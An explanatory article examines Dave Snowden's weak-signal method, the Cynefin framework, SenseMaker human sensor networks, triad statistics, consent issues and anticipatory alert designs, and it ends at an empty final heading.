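# Dave Snowden on weak signals, human sensor networks and anticipatory triggers

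## Why Snowden looks for weak signals instead of predicting

Dave Snowden (born 1954) is a Welsh management consultant who works on how organisations make decisions under uncertainty. He holds that nobody can predict how a complex social system will develop, but that people can notice changes already under way in it early enough to respond. He calls these early changes weak signals. *Needles in Haystacks* (2020), a blog post he wrote for his firm, the Cynefin Company, describes a weak signal as something small and inconsequential now that later proves to have mattered more than anyone thought. The strategy scholar Igor Ansoff used the term before him, by 1975, when people wondered why nobody had foreseen the oil crisis. Snowden applies it to terrorism and to trouble among staff or customers that has not yet come into the open.

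Snowden studied philosophy and joined IBM in 1996 when it bought his employer, Data Sciences. There he studied how people in organisations pass on knowledge through stories, and from 1999 he developed the Cynefin framework, a scheme for matching the way decisions are made to the situation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, and other government agencies, notably in Singapore, paid for some of this work. He left IBM in 2004 and a year later founded Cognitive Edge, now the Cynefin Company. It sells SenseMaker, software for collecting people's stories and showing patterns in them, so most accounts of his method come from someone with a commercial interest in it.

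### Complex systems and the Cynefin framework

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that change in response to one another, so nobody can predict its future states. Some natural examples are fairly easy to simulate on a computer; a flock of birds takes only three simple rules. In *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), Snowden and Kurtz, then a researcher at IBM, give three reasons why people are harder to simulate. A person has several identities and moves between them, so a dissenter may side with the majority when a common threat appears. People can also change the rules they live by. And unlike ants, which react only to what is near them, people react to events half a world away. Snowden and Kurtz still use simulations to explore possibilities, but they do not expect them to predict any time soon what people will do in a particular circumstance.

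The Cynefin framework sorts situations by how cause relates to effect. Its name, pronounced kuh-NEV-in, is a Welsh word meaning roughly "habitat". The last column below follows Cognitive Edge's *Weak signal detection* (2015), which Snowden first wrote as a proposal for a client.

| Domain | Cause and effect | Order of work | How to watch for trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Repeatable and plain to any reasonable person | Sense, categorise, respond | Standard screening |
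| Complicated | Repeatable, but it takes analysis or an expert to find them | Sense, analyse, respond | Trust the expert |
| Complex | Visible only afterwards, and may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond | Look for clusters among the outliers |
| Chaotic | None that anyone can perceive | Act, sense, respond | Sensor networks |

A fifth domain, confused, covers the state of not knowing which of the other four applies. (The names have shifted over the years. In 2003 the clear and complicated domains were "known" and "knowable".)

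To illustrate the complex domain, Kurtz and Snowden tell a story about a group of West Point graduates who had to run playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives, drew up backup plans, and produced chaos. They then watched experienced teachers, who let the children play freely at first and afterwards encouraged the patterns they liked and broke up those they did not. The anecdote shows what Snowden means by probing, which is to make a small intervention, see what follows, and then intervene again.

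In Snowden's view, an observer can know such a system's disposition, meaning how ready it currently is to change in different directions. Suppose that many people in a company tell resentful stories about the same manager. The company is then disposed towards a walkout or a run of resignations, but an observer can't infer from this that either will happen, let alone when.

### What the argument rules out

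Pieced together from the 2003 and 2015 papers, the case for watching dispositions runs roughly as follows.

1. In a complex system a pattern of cause and effect may hold for a while, but nobody can be sure that it will hold next time.
2. Once something has happened, the path that led to it looks logical. Other paths would have looked just as logical had the system taken them. Kurtz and Snowden call this retrospective coherence.
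3. More data do not cure the problem, because it takes the outcome to show which few items among thousands were the relevant ones.
4. People mostly notice what fits their past experience, and success strengthens the habit.

So an organisation should track the system's present disposition, spread the work of noticing among many different people, and try small experiments that can fail without much harm.

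Only the claim about unreliable patterns bears directly on prediction, and it does not rule out every kind of forecast. If causes do not repeat reliably, an official cannot say that a particular protest will become a riot on Thursday, but may still be able to estimate that about one in twenty protests of that kind do. That estimate requires the pattern to hold only on average and for as long as the forecast runs, and Kurtz and Snowden allow that patterns in the complex domain may repeat for a time. Weather forecasters are in the same position. John Casti and Leena Ilmola make this comparison in *Thinking about the Future* (2008), a collection on Singapore's horizon-scanning programme to which Snowden also contributed. They argue that many things might happen but not all are equally likely, and that the mood of a population helps to rank them.

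To exclude probabilities as well, Snowden would need the stronger claim that past frequencies carry no information about the next case, either because the system changes before anyone can count enough cases or because nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. That is plausible for events without precedent. *Looking for Trouble*, an opinion piece from Singapore's Civil Service College, makes the point about computational models, which are even less sensitive than people to first-of-a-kind events because they assume continuity with the past. But most of what happens in complex systems has some precedent. Snowden also concedes a good deal when he writes in 2015 that one can know which directions of change are more plausible than others, since that is already a rough ranking by likelihood.

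The point about hindsight, if anything, favours the forecasters, because hindsight distorts the lessons people draw from old cases but has little effect on a probability somebody wrote down beforehand. Snowden is surely right that an analyst can't connect the dots by hand in so much data, but it doesn't follow that no statistical method could find regularities in it.

The Cynefin framework cannot settle the matter either. A user puts a situation in the complex domain by judging that its causes do not repeat, so the classification is not evidence for that judgment. Kurtz and Snowden themselves say the framework's value lies more in its effect on the people who use it than in empirical verification. They add that people can move a system from complexity into order and hold it there until it becomes predictable. Whether forecasting works therefore has to be determined case by case.

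A more modest defence of Snowden's approach does not depend on prediction being impossible. The psychologist Gary Klein, who worked with him in Singapore, distinguishes anticipating from predicting. In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, Klein (2018) describes anticipation as preparing to respond, and says it directs attention to the most threatening events, which need not be the most predictable. Someone who accepts a forecast of a 2% chance of a coup still has to decide what to monitor.

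### See, attend, act

Snowden's claim about what people notice would hold even in a perfectly predictable world. He explains it with a model he calls see-attend-act, which treats seeing data, paying attention to it and acting on it as three separate steps, each of which can fail. He is arguing against the assumption that the right information, delivered to competent people at the right time, produces the right decision. He often cites the Raytheon engineer of the 1940s who found that a chocolate bar had melted in his pocket while he was working on an early radar. Others had seen the same effect, but this engineer paid attention to it and was in a position to act on it, which led to the microwave oven.

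The 2015 paper lists five obstacles. Experts tend to miss what lies outside their expertise. The volume of data hides the few items that matter. Intermediaries between the source and the decision-maker summarise the material according to their own assumptions, and middle managers may drop what threatens their interests, perhaps without knowing it. Courtiers, whose power depends on influence over the person at the top, keep bad news away. Decision-makers interpret what they hear in terms of what worked for them before. Summaries and courtiers stop a signal that somebody lower down has already seen, while expertise and past success make people discount what they see.

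In his 2020 post Snowden adds, following Klein, that these habits are better called heuristics than biases, because they save effort and are usually right. Someone being charged by a lion, for example, should react without first looking it up in a catalogue of African animals. He infers that training will not remove these habits and that organisations should design around them.

His favourite evidence is a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and in the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. They found that 83% of the radiologists did not see the gorilla, and eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in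 plain view while paying attention to another task.

The result only partly supports Snowden's reading of it as a warning about expertise. According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a later paper on the same phenomenon, four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the novices did, so the experts did slightly better. Skilled basketball players, too, were more likely than beginners to spot the gorilla in the well-known film of people passing a ball, although the same paper concludes that expertise can also make the blindness worse. There is little research on radiologists, and the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology. A lung scan is also a clear example of the complicated domain in the Cynefin framework, where the advice is to trust the expert.

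The experiment gives some support to Snowden's remedy, which is to have many people look. If each radiologist had an independent one-in-six chance of noticing, at least one of ten would notice about 84% of the time, and at least one of 25 about 99% of the time. Adding readers helps less if their chances aren't independent, for example because they confer or share the same training and blind spot. More readers will also raise more false alarms.

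Snowden also stresses independence, but with a claim that the experiment does not seem to support. The Joint Research Centre (2021), the European Commission's science service, published a crisis field guide by Snowden and the designer Alessandro Rancati. According to the guide, the few radiologists who noticed the gorilla gave up their view after talking with the majority who had missed it, so organisations should hear from such people before others influence them. The abstract of the 2013 paper describes what the radiologists saw and where they looked, but it reports no conversation among them. The 17% were only four people, so even a real change of mind among them would prove little. Snowden has better evidence of his own for the worry that groups talk their members out of good observations.

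### The Singapore experiment

That evidence comes from a pilot study for the Future Systems Directorate of Singapore's Ministry of Defence. Snowden, Klein, Chew Lock Pin and Cheryl Ann Teh presented it at a command-and-control symposium in 2007, and *Thinking about the Future* reprints it. The directorate wanted to know whether certain group techniques would help soldiers and intelligence staff pick up weak signals.

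Seven teams of four or five people took part, 34 people in all, each team working for about three hours on one of two scenarios built to mislead. Four teams had to plan a military operation. The organisers adapted the task from a staff-college exercise that many participants knew, so that they would expect a conventional attack, while scattered details pointed to a different one. The other three teams had to work out the nature, place and time of a terrorist attack from an almost continuous stream of messages, some of them false or irrelevant. Each team worked normally for a while before the experimenters brought in their techniques:

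- In the Crystal Ball exercise, the experimenters tell a team that its information is right but its assessment is wrong, and the team has to find another assessment that fits.
- In Ritualised Dissent, a spokesperson presents the team's ideas to a group that has done the same task, then turns around and listens in silence while that group attacks them. With no chance to reply, the spokesperson has no rebuttal to prepare.
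- In Future Backwards, a team traces the turning points that led to the present, then imagines an impossibly good and an impossibly bad future and works backwards from each to a point before the present.
- In attractor and barrier framing, the team sets aside chains of cause and effect and describes what draws events in a certain direction, what blocks them, and which of these things it can control.

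At three points, participants also individually wrote down whatever had struck them. The resulting 77 anecdotes show that typically half of a team had noticed the weak signals early on, but the team as a whole then either discussed and dismissed them or never mentioned them. One participant had worked out the enemy's intention by the end of the first run, when hardly any signals were available. So the teams had the information but failed at the later step of attending to it, which the experimenters had not expected.

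How much the techniques helped is harder to tell. After the Crystal Ball exercise, teams came much closer to the truth, and noticed, for example, that the critical date was Singapore's National Day. But the exercise told them that their reading was false, which was a valuable hint in a scenario designed to make the obvious reading false. Nobody outside the laboratory could give them that hint. A fair test would include scenarios in which the first assessment was correct, to see how many teams abandon a right answer after the exercise. After Future Backwards and the framing exercise, more individuals recorded weak signals, and the signals appeared more often in the teams' plans. But the techniques came late in each run, when more of the clues had arrived, and this may explain the improvement. Observers also thought that participants deferred less to rank, although the experimenters say that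 no other measure supports this.

Situation-awareness calibration is the only outcome reported with a number. The experimenters interrupted the exercise and asked each member about the team's immediate goal, their own part in it, their worries, the current threat, and how things would look in 24 hours or a month. The scores rose in five teams, by 10% on average, and fell in the other two. If each team's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of seven would rise about 23% of the time. The measure also mainly captures how far team members share a picture of the situation, rather than how well they spot weak signals. A team that agrees on the wrong enemy plan could score well, and the experimenters worry that raising the score could reduce useful differences of opinion. They also listed the calibration exercise as one of their interventions, so they used it both to change the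 teams and to measure the change.

Noticing more did not reliably lead to better plans. Twice, teams that had been through Ritualised Dissent revised their plans to allow for surprises, began to question the data from their superiors, and came fairly close to predicting the ending. At the other extreme, one team heard criticism from a panel of senior outside experts, used none of it, and believed that the panel had endorsed its plan. Separate questioning showed that its members differed widely, and that one of them was close to the right answer. Klein seems to have taken this side of the study seriously. His 2018 slides list it, alongside the 9/11 attacks and the Challenger disaster, among examples of organisations suppressing warnings.

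The experiment remains a small pilot, run by the people who had developed or supplied the techniques. They acknowledge that they formulated see-attend-act only after the experiment, which they had not designed to separate the three steps, and they call for a series of further experiments to do so. Snowden has described the work more boldly elsewhere. In an online argument that he reproduced in the Cynefin Company's *Sorry David I don't read anything apart from stories…* (2008), he speaks of "controlled experiments" and a "significant increase" in weak signal detection. The published chapter mentions a control group but gives no figures for it and reports no test of significance. All seven teams appear in the before-and-after calibration results, so it is unclear which was the control. It would be fairer to call the work a promising pilot. The evidence that individuals saw what their teams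 ignored is much stronger than the evidence that the techniques corrected the problem.

### Cevolini's objection

The sociologist Alberto Cevolini has questioned the concept of a weak signal. People call a signal weak, and regret having missed it, when it was a faint sign of a large change, but they can know that only after the outcome. In his view, it was people's attention that was weak. Before the outcome, nobody can tell which of a society's signals are weak, so nobody can set out to look for them.

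Snowden's definition is vulnerable to this objection because it explicitly relies on hindsight. His best reply is probably to give up the definition and keep the method. Without knowing how things will turn out, an observer can tell that a report is unlike the others, that several odd reports resemble one another, or that two members of a team read the situation differently from the other three. An alert can then prompt a decision-maker to look closely at the oddity without a prediction of what it will lead to, and "weak signal" becomes a name for the oddities that turned out to matter.

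This seems right as far as it goes, but it turns a matter of definition into an empirical assumption that unusual reports come before large changes often enough to justify the time spent on those that don't. To test this, someone would have to record every alert on the day it went out and count the false alarms as well as the correct warnings. The Singapore experiment could not do this because its designers had planted the signals and written the ending themselves.

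## How a human sensor network collects and interprets stories

Snowden's remedy for missed signals is a human sensor network, a diverse group of people whom a decision-maker can consult quickly. Each member independently reports and interprets what they observe, and his company's SenseMaker software collects the reports. Some of the fullest accounts of how the software works come from academic research rather than early-warning work. In one such study, of Syrian refugees in Lebanon, a reader can follow a single story from beginning to end.

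### From a story to a dot

In the summer of 2016, twelve interviewers with tablets asked people in Beirut, Tripoli and the Beqaa valley about the lives of Syrian girls under 18. In *Making sense of child, early and forced marriage among Syrian refugee girls*, Bartels, Michael and colleagues (2018) explain that they wanted to know why families marry their daughters early, but left that subject out of the questions to avoid steering the answers. Each participant chose one of three open prompts, reprinted in *Continuum of sexual and gender-based violence risks among Syrian refugee women*. One asked the participant to imagine a family with girls arriving from Syria, and to tell a story about a Syrian girl in Lebanon that the family could learn from.

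A micro-narrative, as Snowden uses the term, can be a short account, a remark or a picture. In one account, an unmarried girl described a father who forced his 16-year-old daughter to marry an older man. The husband drank and beat her, and she divorced him and went home. The father kept all his daughters out of school, woke them at two in the morning to gather potatoes, and spent their wages on himself.

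The girl then interpreted the story herself, which Snowden calls self-signification. One question used a triad, a triangle with a quality at each corner, on which respondents place a dot to show the balance among the three. When asked what her story was mainly about, she chose an equal mix of education, protection and financial security. Other questions used a slider between two extremes, such as girls being protected too much or not enough, or a grid on which participants placed several markers.

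Her dot then joined those of the other participants. A decision-maker using SenseMaker looks at the pattern of dots before opening the stories behind a cluster or an outlier. Cognitive Edge gives two reasons for this order in its 2015 paper. Someone who reads the stories first tends to notice what fits past experience, and the stories can stay confidential until the decision-maker can explain why they matter. For large collections, the software draws a landscape in which hollows represent stable patterns and peaks represent unstable ones. The decision-maker then asks how to get more stories like these and fewer like those.

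The Lebanon team also started with the dots and used the stories to explain them. This saved a lot of work because they didn't have to transcribe and translate all 1,422 recordings. But this approach can miss weak signals. If someone reports something extraordinary and places the dot in the middle of an ordinary cluster, the team has no reason to read the story. Reading a random sample of the stories as well would help a little.

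### Distributed ethnography

An ethnographer traditionally lives in a community for a year or more to describe it. In The Cynefin Co's *Effective Ethnography* (2016), Snowden argues that this is too slow and expensive to repeat in every community, and that the observer is biased anyway. He prefers community members to collect and interpret the material, and says children are brilliant at it. An anthropologist at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, called this the first example of distributed ethnography, and Snowden kept the phrase.

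Snowden's distrust of intermediaries comes partly from personal experience. At a design seminar years earlier, a scribe kept misreporting his contributions and, when pressed, said he was writing down what Snowden "really meant to say".

The Lebanon study illustrates what an intermediary might lose. A girl who had fled to Lebanon at 12 said that an older man had sexually harassed her there, and that her parents forced her to marry when they found out. A researcher would probably have classified this as a failure to protect her, but the girl marked it as too much protection. Girls and mothers generally leaned towards that answer, while fathers and other men more often answered that girls were not protected enough.

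Distributed ethnography doesn't fully replace the older kind, because a resident observer can notice what local people take for granted and would never think to mention. In *Implementation of a SenseMaker® research project among Syrian refugees in Lebanon*, Bakhache, Michael and colleagues (2017) concede that the stories collected were shorter and sometimes less rich than those from in-depth interviews, because the interviewers asked no follow-up questions. Some stories also still passed through an intermediary: when participants were uneasy about being recorded, the interviewer retold the story in his or her own voice.

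### Scales with no right answer

Snowden wants scales to be abstract, with no evidently right answer, so that respondents can't easily give the answer they think somebody wants. If an employer asks staff to rate from one to five how well their manager listens, everyone can see which answer is safe. A triad could instead ask whether a decision in the story rested on rules, experience or instinct. *The association between perceived psychosocial support and resilience among Venezuelan migrant women*, which used the same approach, states that the options should be all positive, all negative or all neutral.

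The rule is sensible, but it protects only the dots, because an employee who fears her manager can still choose a harmless story to tell. People can also invent stories, and so can those who collect them. *Engage. Empower. Enact* (Doyle and Smith, 2021), a brochure from the company's Cynefin Centre, therefore goes much too far in claiming that citizen sensor networks provide data that "cannot be faked". Bakhache and colleagues flagged every interview shorter than ten minutes and checked the recording against the answers, so they evidently did not rely on the scales to prevent invented stories.

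A triad can also lead respondents, because they choose where to put the dot but not what the corners are. If their story is about something else, they can only mark the question as not applicable. Researchers can reduce the problem by designing the scales with the people who will use them, as *Associations between child marriage and food insecurity in Zimbabwe* did with adolescent girls. In commercial projects, clients also influence the scales. A consultant on Cognitive Edge's blog recalls that some early clients challenged or rejected their results, and now has each client approve the scales before translation starts. This may make clients trust the results more, but it also lets an organisation with something to hide influence how its staff can describe it.

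### The arithmetic of a triad

A dot in a triad stands for three weights that sum to 1. If the corners are education, protection and financial security, a dot at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) means the story is mostly about education, somewhat about protection and slightly about financial security.

These weights are shares, so they carry no information about amounts. A story that is intensely about all three things and a story that is barely about any of them both belong at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A respondent who did not understand the question may well put the dot there too. The fixed sum also creates correlations. When one weight rises, at least one of the others has to fall. For weights x, y and z, this means that

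Var(x) + Cov(x, y) + Cov(x, z) = 0,

so if x varies at all, at least one of the two covariances is negative. An analyst who finds that people who stress education stress money less may have discovered only that the shares add up to 1.

Averages can mislead even more. If half the dots lie at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and half at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), where there are no dots. A minister who saw only the mean would think people want a balance of education and protection, when they are split into two camps.

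Bartels and colleagues used the geometric mean, which suits shares better because it works with ratios. To calculate it, one multiplies the n values for each corner, takes the nth root, and rescales the three results so that they sum to 1. In the example, the result is about (0.425, 0.425, 0.15), which still doesn't match anyone's answer, so one needs to look at the whole cloud of dots whichever average is used.

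The geometric mean also has a weakness, because a dot on the edge of the triangle has a weight of zero for the opposite corner, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The analyst therefore has to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice affects the result. If ten dots in a hundred have a zero for a corner, using 0.001 instead of 0.01 lowers that corner's geometric mean by about a fifth before rescaling. Zeros are a practical worry because Bakhache and colleagues found that participants tended to put their dots at the extremes, and had to train the interviewers to explain that participants could also use the space in between.

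To compare groups, Bartels and colleagues drew a 95% confidence ellipse around each group's mean and treated two groups as different if their ellipses did not overlap. This rule is cautious for a single comparison, but the team looked at the plots first and then tested the questions where the groups seemed to differ. Differences chosen this way pass a test by chance more often than the nominal 5% of the time. The result on protection is probably strong enough to trust despite this, since its P value was below 0.001, but a borderline result would not be.

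### What users of SenseMaker have found

The Lebanon team collected its 1,422 stories from 1,346 people in seven weeks. Nobody had asked about child marriage, but 332 of the stories were about it and another 245 mentioned it, about 40% in all. Female participants more often told stories about protection or education, and male participants more often told stories about financial security or the sexual exploitation of girls. The researchers conclude that programmes against child marriage may work better if they approach men and women differently.

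The 40% is weak evidence of how often the subject is on refugees' minds, or of how well open prompts work, because this was a convenience sample and the researchers had sought out married girls and men married to Syrian girls. Those two groups supplied 425 of the stories, or three in ten. The difference between the sexes may also partly reflect what people are willing to tell a woman or a man, since women interviewed the girls and mothers while men interviewed the men.

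Bakhache and colleagues judged SenseMaker efficient and well received. They estimated that it took up about a tenth of the budget, half of it for analysis, but they had no parallel study using another method for comparison. They complained mostly about the software, which could not enlarge small text or skip irrelevant questions and scrambled exported text containing Arabic commas.

Triple-S, a rural water supply project run by the IRC International Water and Sanitation Centre in The Hague, had less success with SenseMaker. Casella, Magara and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Triple-S Project SenseMaker® Experience* why the project dropped the method after 18 months. It had collected 1,256 stories in Ghana and 390 in Uganda, but no more than 120 from water professionals working internationally. Staff and partners felt that the stories only confirmed what they already knew. A SenseMaker consultant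 reanalysed the data and found nothing surprising either.

Casella and colleagues mostly blame how they used the method. They had no proper sampling frame, and had at first understood from Cognitive Edge that this would not affect the results. They collected stories too rarely to see change over time, and their training was inadequate. Self-selection was severe among some groups. In Uganda, the project emailed more than 100 professionals, and fewer than a tenth replied. They do not dismiss SenseMaker, and mention promising results elsewhere.

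Their account suggests another explanation. The team derived its scales from the programme's objectives and intended changes, so respondents could place their stories only on dimensions already in the programme's plans. The stories could still have contained surprises, but anyone looking at the dots was unlikely to find them. There may also have been nothing surprising to find, and nobody can tell whether the team missed a signal without some independent record of what was changing in the water sector.

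SenseMaker is proprietary, so users depend on the company for licences and hosting, but this dependence is limited. Bartels and colleagues exported their data and analysed them in ordinary statistical software. Researchers can also use triads without SenseMaker. *Emergency department care experiences among members of equity-deserving groups* used Spryng.io for much the same procedure.

### Why the observers must not confer

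If each member of a network has the radiologists' 17% chance of noticing an anomaly, at least one of 25 members judging independently will almost certainly notice it. But false alarms also accumulate. If each member has a 2% chance of seeing an anomaly where there is none, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 25 will raise a false alarm.

A decision-maker could wait until two members report the same thing. With 25 members, this lowers false alarms to about 9%, and the network still catches 94% of real anomalies. But it works only if the members have not conferred. If one has persuaded the other, the two reports contain a single observation. Keeping members apart therefore keeps their agreement informative, and it also prevents a majority from talking a lone observer out of a good observation.

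Keeping members separate does not help with blind spots they already share. Suppose that nobody in the network would recognise 40% of anomalies, and that each member's overall chance of noticing one is still 17%. Ten members then catch 58% of anomalies and 25 catch 60%, and adding more people like them cannot raise the figure further. Adding one person with a different background would help more than adding a hundred similar ones. Convenience sampling makes such people harder to reach. *I don’t know if we’ll ever live in harmony* reports that researchers in Lebanon recruited partly through the contacts of the women's organisation that ran the fieldwork.

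In their field guide for the European Commission, Snowden and Rancati (2021) insist that members assess a situation with no chance of cross-connection. They also recommend giving participants access to the pool of stories, because people tire of consultations that give them nothing back. These recommendations conflict, because members who have just read one another's accounts are no longer independent. A simple solution would be to open the pool only after everyone has answered.

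### What the field guide advises governments to do

Snowden and Rancati tell governments to build networks for everyday purposes before a crisis, then activate them when one occurs. By then, members will know the tools and decision-makers will have had time to learn the network's biases. New employees could keep learning journals for three to six months and interview senior staff. Embassy staff could record their meetings as they happen and be excused from writing reports. Schools could give pupils materials for interviewing people in their communities, and sports clubs, churches and scout groups could do something similar.

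Another advantage of the journals, which Snowden and Rancati stress, is that people write them before anyone knows how the crisis will end, so hindsight can't distort their accounts of what they noticed.

In a crisis, the government sends the network a text, picture or video. Members interpret it on the scales, add a short narrative, and may also describe how they think events could develop. Snowden and Rancati call this mass situational assessment, and the company sells it as MassSense. Cognitive Edge's 2015 paper proposes six triads per report, few enough for many people to answer quickly.

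Snowden and Rancati say a project needs as many responses as it takes to identify "emerging coherence". This rule is risky, because an analyst who stops as soon as a pattern appears will sometimes stop at one produced by chance. Bakhache and colleagues followed the company's firmer rule of thumb, which is to collect at least 300 stories per location. That should leave at least 50 in each subgroup.

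The field guide describes several cases. In Malmö, Sweden, the city government worked with a youth organisation that trained 40 young people on work placements to collect stories about the city's future. In its second year, the project gathered over 5,000 stories in two months as a baseline for planning. If there were still 40 collectors, each gathered about 125 stories on average, so the collection depends heavily on whom they chose to approach. In Wales, the Future Generations Commissioner's People's Platform asked the public about the country's biggest challenges, both immediate and 25 years ahead. In Afghanistan, company commanders kept field journals instead of patrol reports, and Snowden and Rancati call the combination of these journals with drones and other military sensors "extremely efficient".

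None of these cases includes a measured outcome. Snowden and Rancati don't report any warning that arrived earlier because of the new method, or compare the method with the patrol reports or surveys it replaced. The Malmö numbers show that a city can collect a great many stories quickly, but not that it made better decisions as a result. There is even less evidence for emergency use. Doyle and Smith's brochure, from the same year, names case studies for journals and citizen journalism, but says only "coming soon" for MassSense and for rapid requests to people near a disaster or terrorist attack.

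Bojan Radej, in *Cynefin hits again*, criticises the field guide on more theoretical grounds. He argues that complexity lies between order and chaos, that it unfolds over decades, and that planned crisis management meant to restore stability is the wrong model for it. Much of this is a dispute over what to call complex, and a government facing a flood could use a sensor network under either definition. Radej does not discuss the networks, but he also complains that Snowden and Rancati, like others in the design tradition, leave out the logical justification for their recommendations, and the missing outcomes support that complaint.

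### Consent

Snowden and Rancati write that a network's members may join "either as conscripts or volunteers". They mention consent in a parenthesis, while explaining that people who take part for local benefits also become members of a sensor network "of considerable power". Consent deserves fuller discussion, because Doyle (2021), in *Citizen Sensor Network*, makes reuse for other purposes the last step in building a network, and agreeing to describe a sports club does not mean agreeing to report on a riot.

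New employees may find it hard to refuse a journal that their employer assigns during induction. It is even harder for pupils to refuse if the interviews count as schoolwork, and the relatives and neighbours in their stories may never learn that a government can read them. Anonymity helps less than it seems to, since a story about a small office or street can identify people without naming them. Doyle and Smith also suggest that officials could use SenseMaker to engage a group of citizens "during a time of high activism or resistance to policy change", which some of those citizens would reasonably call surveillance.

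The Lebanon researchers took more care. Their interviewers followed a script, found a private place to talk, obtained consent on the tablet before recording, and offered every participant a card with a support hotline. A government could adopt similar rules, ask for consent again whenever the purpose changes, and let people leave without penalty. This would serve its own interests, because people who suspect that their stories may be used against them will withhold the observations the network exists to collect.

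## When an alert should reach a decision-maker

A government that runs a human sensor network all year will collect far more stories than its officials can read, so it needs a rule for when to interrupt them. Snowden proposes the anticipatory trigger, which he also calls an anticipatory alert. It prompts a person to look closely at something but does not predict what will happen.

An anticipatory trigger differs from the other warnings a hospital ward might use. A forecast gives the chance of a named event, such as a 6% chance that a patient will be readmitted within a month. A risk score ranks patients by how likely they are to come to a particular harm. An alarm reports a known event that has already begun, such as a falling heart rate. An anticipatory trigger would only prompt the doctor to look at the patient again before signing the discharge form. In practice it can resemble a risk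 score, because a hospital that messages its doctors about every patient above some cut-off is also directing their attention. But a risk score requires someone to define the harm first, whereas an anticipatory trigger leaves the doctor to find out what, if anything, is wrong.

Snowden set out the aim of these alerts in two 2014 blog posts for the Cynefin Company. In the later post, he traces the idea to his work with Gary Klein in Singapore and says that people should move from anticipating events to triggering "anticipatory awareness". He compares this to a long drive, during which the driver barely notices the road until something happens ahead. An alert should produce the same jolt once a change is plausible enough to be worth a closer look. In the earlier post, *Anticipatory alert* (2014), one alert prompts a social worker to stay in a home and ask more questions, and another prompts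 a doctor to check again before discharging a patient. Both examples came from research that Snowden was still planning, so they illustrate the idea but don't show that it works.

(The "trigger points" in the Cynefin Company's *Triggering attention in Cynefin* (2015) are something else. They are moments when a project may be moving between domains of the Cynefin framework and its managers should think again.)

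### Clusters and classifiers

Cognitive Edge's 2015 paper describes two ways to produce such alerts. One uses SenseMaker's landscape of stories. The system alerts a senior decision-maker when outliers, stories far from all the others, start to gather in one part of the landscape and reach a set level. A single outlier may mean nothing.

The paper gives no rule for setting the alert level, which affects both how often false alarms occur and which real clusters are missed. Suppose 60 outlying stories a month fall purely at random across a map of 30 equal regions. If six stories in any one region triggered an alert, chance alone would trigger one in more than one month in three. Raising the level to eight would cut this to about one month in forty, but the system would then miss a real cluster of seven. If the network later doubled in size, and doubled the number of stories, a level of eight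 would produce false alarms in more than three months out of four.

On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Snowden describes a version for employees who fear the consequences of speaking up. Someone who experiences a microaggression (a small slight or insult) or suspects fraud records and interprets it, and the system immediately encrypts the report so that nobody can read it again. The system alerts the company only when a pattern appears across several reports. This protects the employee, but decision-makers can't read the stories, as they normally would, to find out what the pattern is about.

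The other mechanism in the 2015 paper starts from past cases. An organisation gathers observations that people recorded before they knew the outcome. Other people who know the outcome then interpret this material on SenseMaker's scales. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, learns to reproduce their interpretations. It then searches the web or the organisation's own files and, when something similar appears, raises an alert that the decision-maker can trace back to its sources.

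The classifier can also keep different groups' views separate. Suppose technical and financial managers disagreed in a characteristic way about projects that later succeeded. If the same disagreement recurs over proposals the company has rejected, somebody should look at those proposals again. Cognitive Edge says that human interpretation reduces false positives, but it gives no figures.

This design risks reintroducing hindsight bias. A nurse's remark that a patient "seemed quiet" looks ominous to anyone who knows that he died, so the classifier may learn what people find ominous afterwards and flag every quiet patient. It would be safer to have people interpret notes from good and bad outcomes without knowing how each case ended, and to add the outcome to the training data as a separate label.

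It is also unclear how far the company has taken the idea. The 2015 paper describes classifiers as an existing capability that came out of counter-terrorism work, and mentions premature hospital discharge as one use under discussion. But in Amplifying Cognition's *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), Snowden still said that anticipatory triggers based on past terrorist cases were a year or two away.

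### Trip wires and novelty

In *Thinking about the Future*, Hoo Tiang Boon suggests a different design, which uses the software Singapore had built for its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) programme to detect self-radicalisation, in which people take up extremist beliefs with little or no direct contact with a terrorist group. Analysts choose "trip wires" in advance, such as a change in personality, association with extremists, stricter religious observance or distance from the family. They weight each one and enter surveillance data on people they are already tracking. The software combines the results into a single index for each person and alerts the analyst when the index nears or passes a "tipping point".

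Hoo calls the scores "indicative at best" because they depend on the analysts' choices and the quality of the data. Someone who marries into a devout family and moves away from home could set off several trip wires at once. Hoo also counts radical but non-violent expression as radicalisation, partly because people who express such views might influence others, and this further increases the number of people who could be flagged.

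The three designs differ in the kinds of novelty they can catch.

| Design | What people fix in advance | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip wires | Indicators, weights and a tipping point | A new person, or a new mix of familiar signs | Anyone who shows none of the chosen signs |
| Classifier | Past cases and interpretations of them | An old pattern in new words or a new setting | A pattern with no precedent among the cases |
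| Clustering | The scales, and how many outliers count as a cluster | Something without precedent, if several people report it | Something that only one person notices, or that looks ordinary on the scales |

Clustering therefore suits Snowden's purpose best, since he cares most about events that nobody has thought of. But an organisation has no past cases of an unprecedented event to help it set the level. Clustering would also have missed the participant in the Singapore experiment who worked out the enemy's intention in the first run, at least until others had the same thought.

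Snowden seems aware of the limits of classifiers. In *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, an interview on the blog of the software company HappySignals, he says that an AI system left to trawl the web will reinforce old prejudices and miss novelty, and that users should design its training data themselves. The interview also recommends using data on earlier changes to alert executives that another may be coming, though not when. Better training data may well remove some prejudices, but it can't include examples of something that has never happened.

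Both designs rely on the decision-maker's own thinking. Futures Garden's *Anticipatory Thinking* breaks Klein's account of what experts do into matching a situation against past ones, following where it is heading, and working through what could lead to what. A classifier can help with matching the situation and a map of clusters with following its direction, but the person who receives the alert still has to work through the consequences.

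### What a false alert costs

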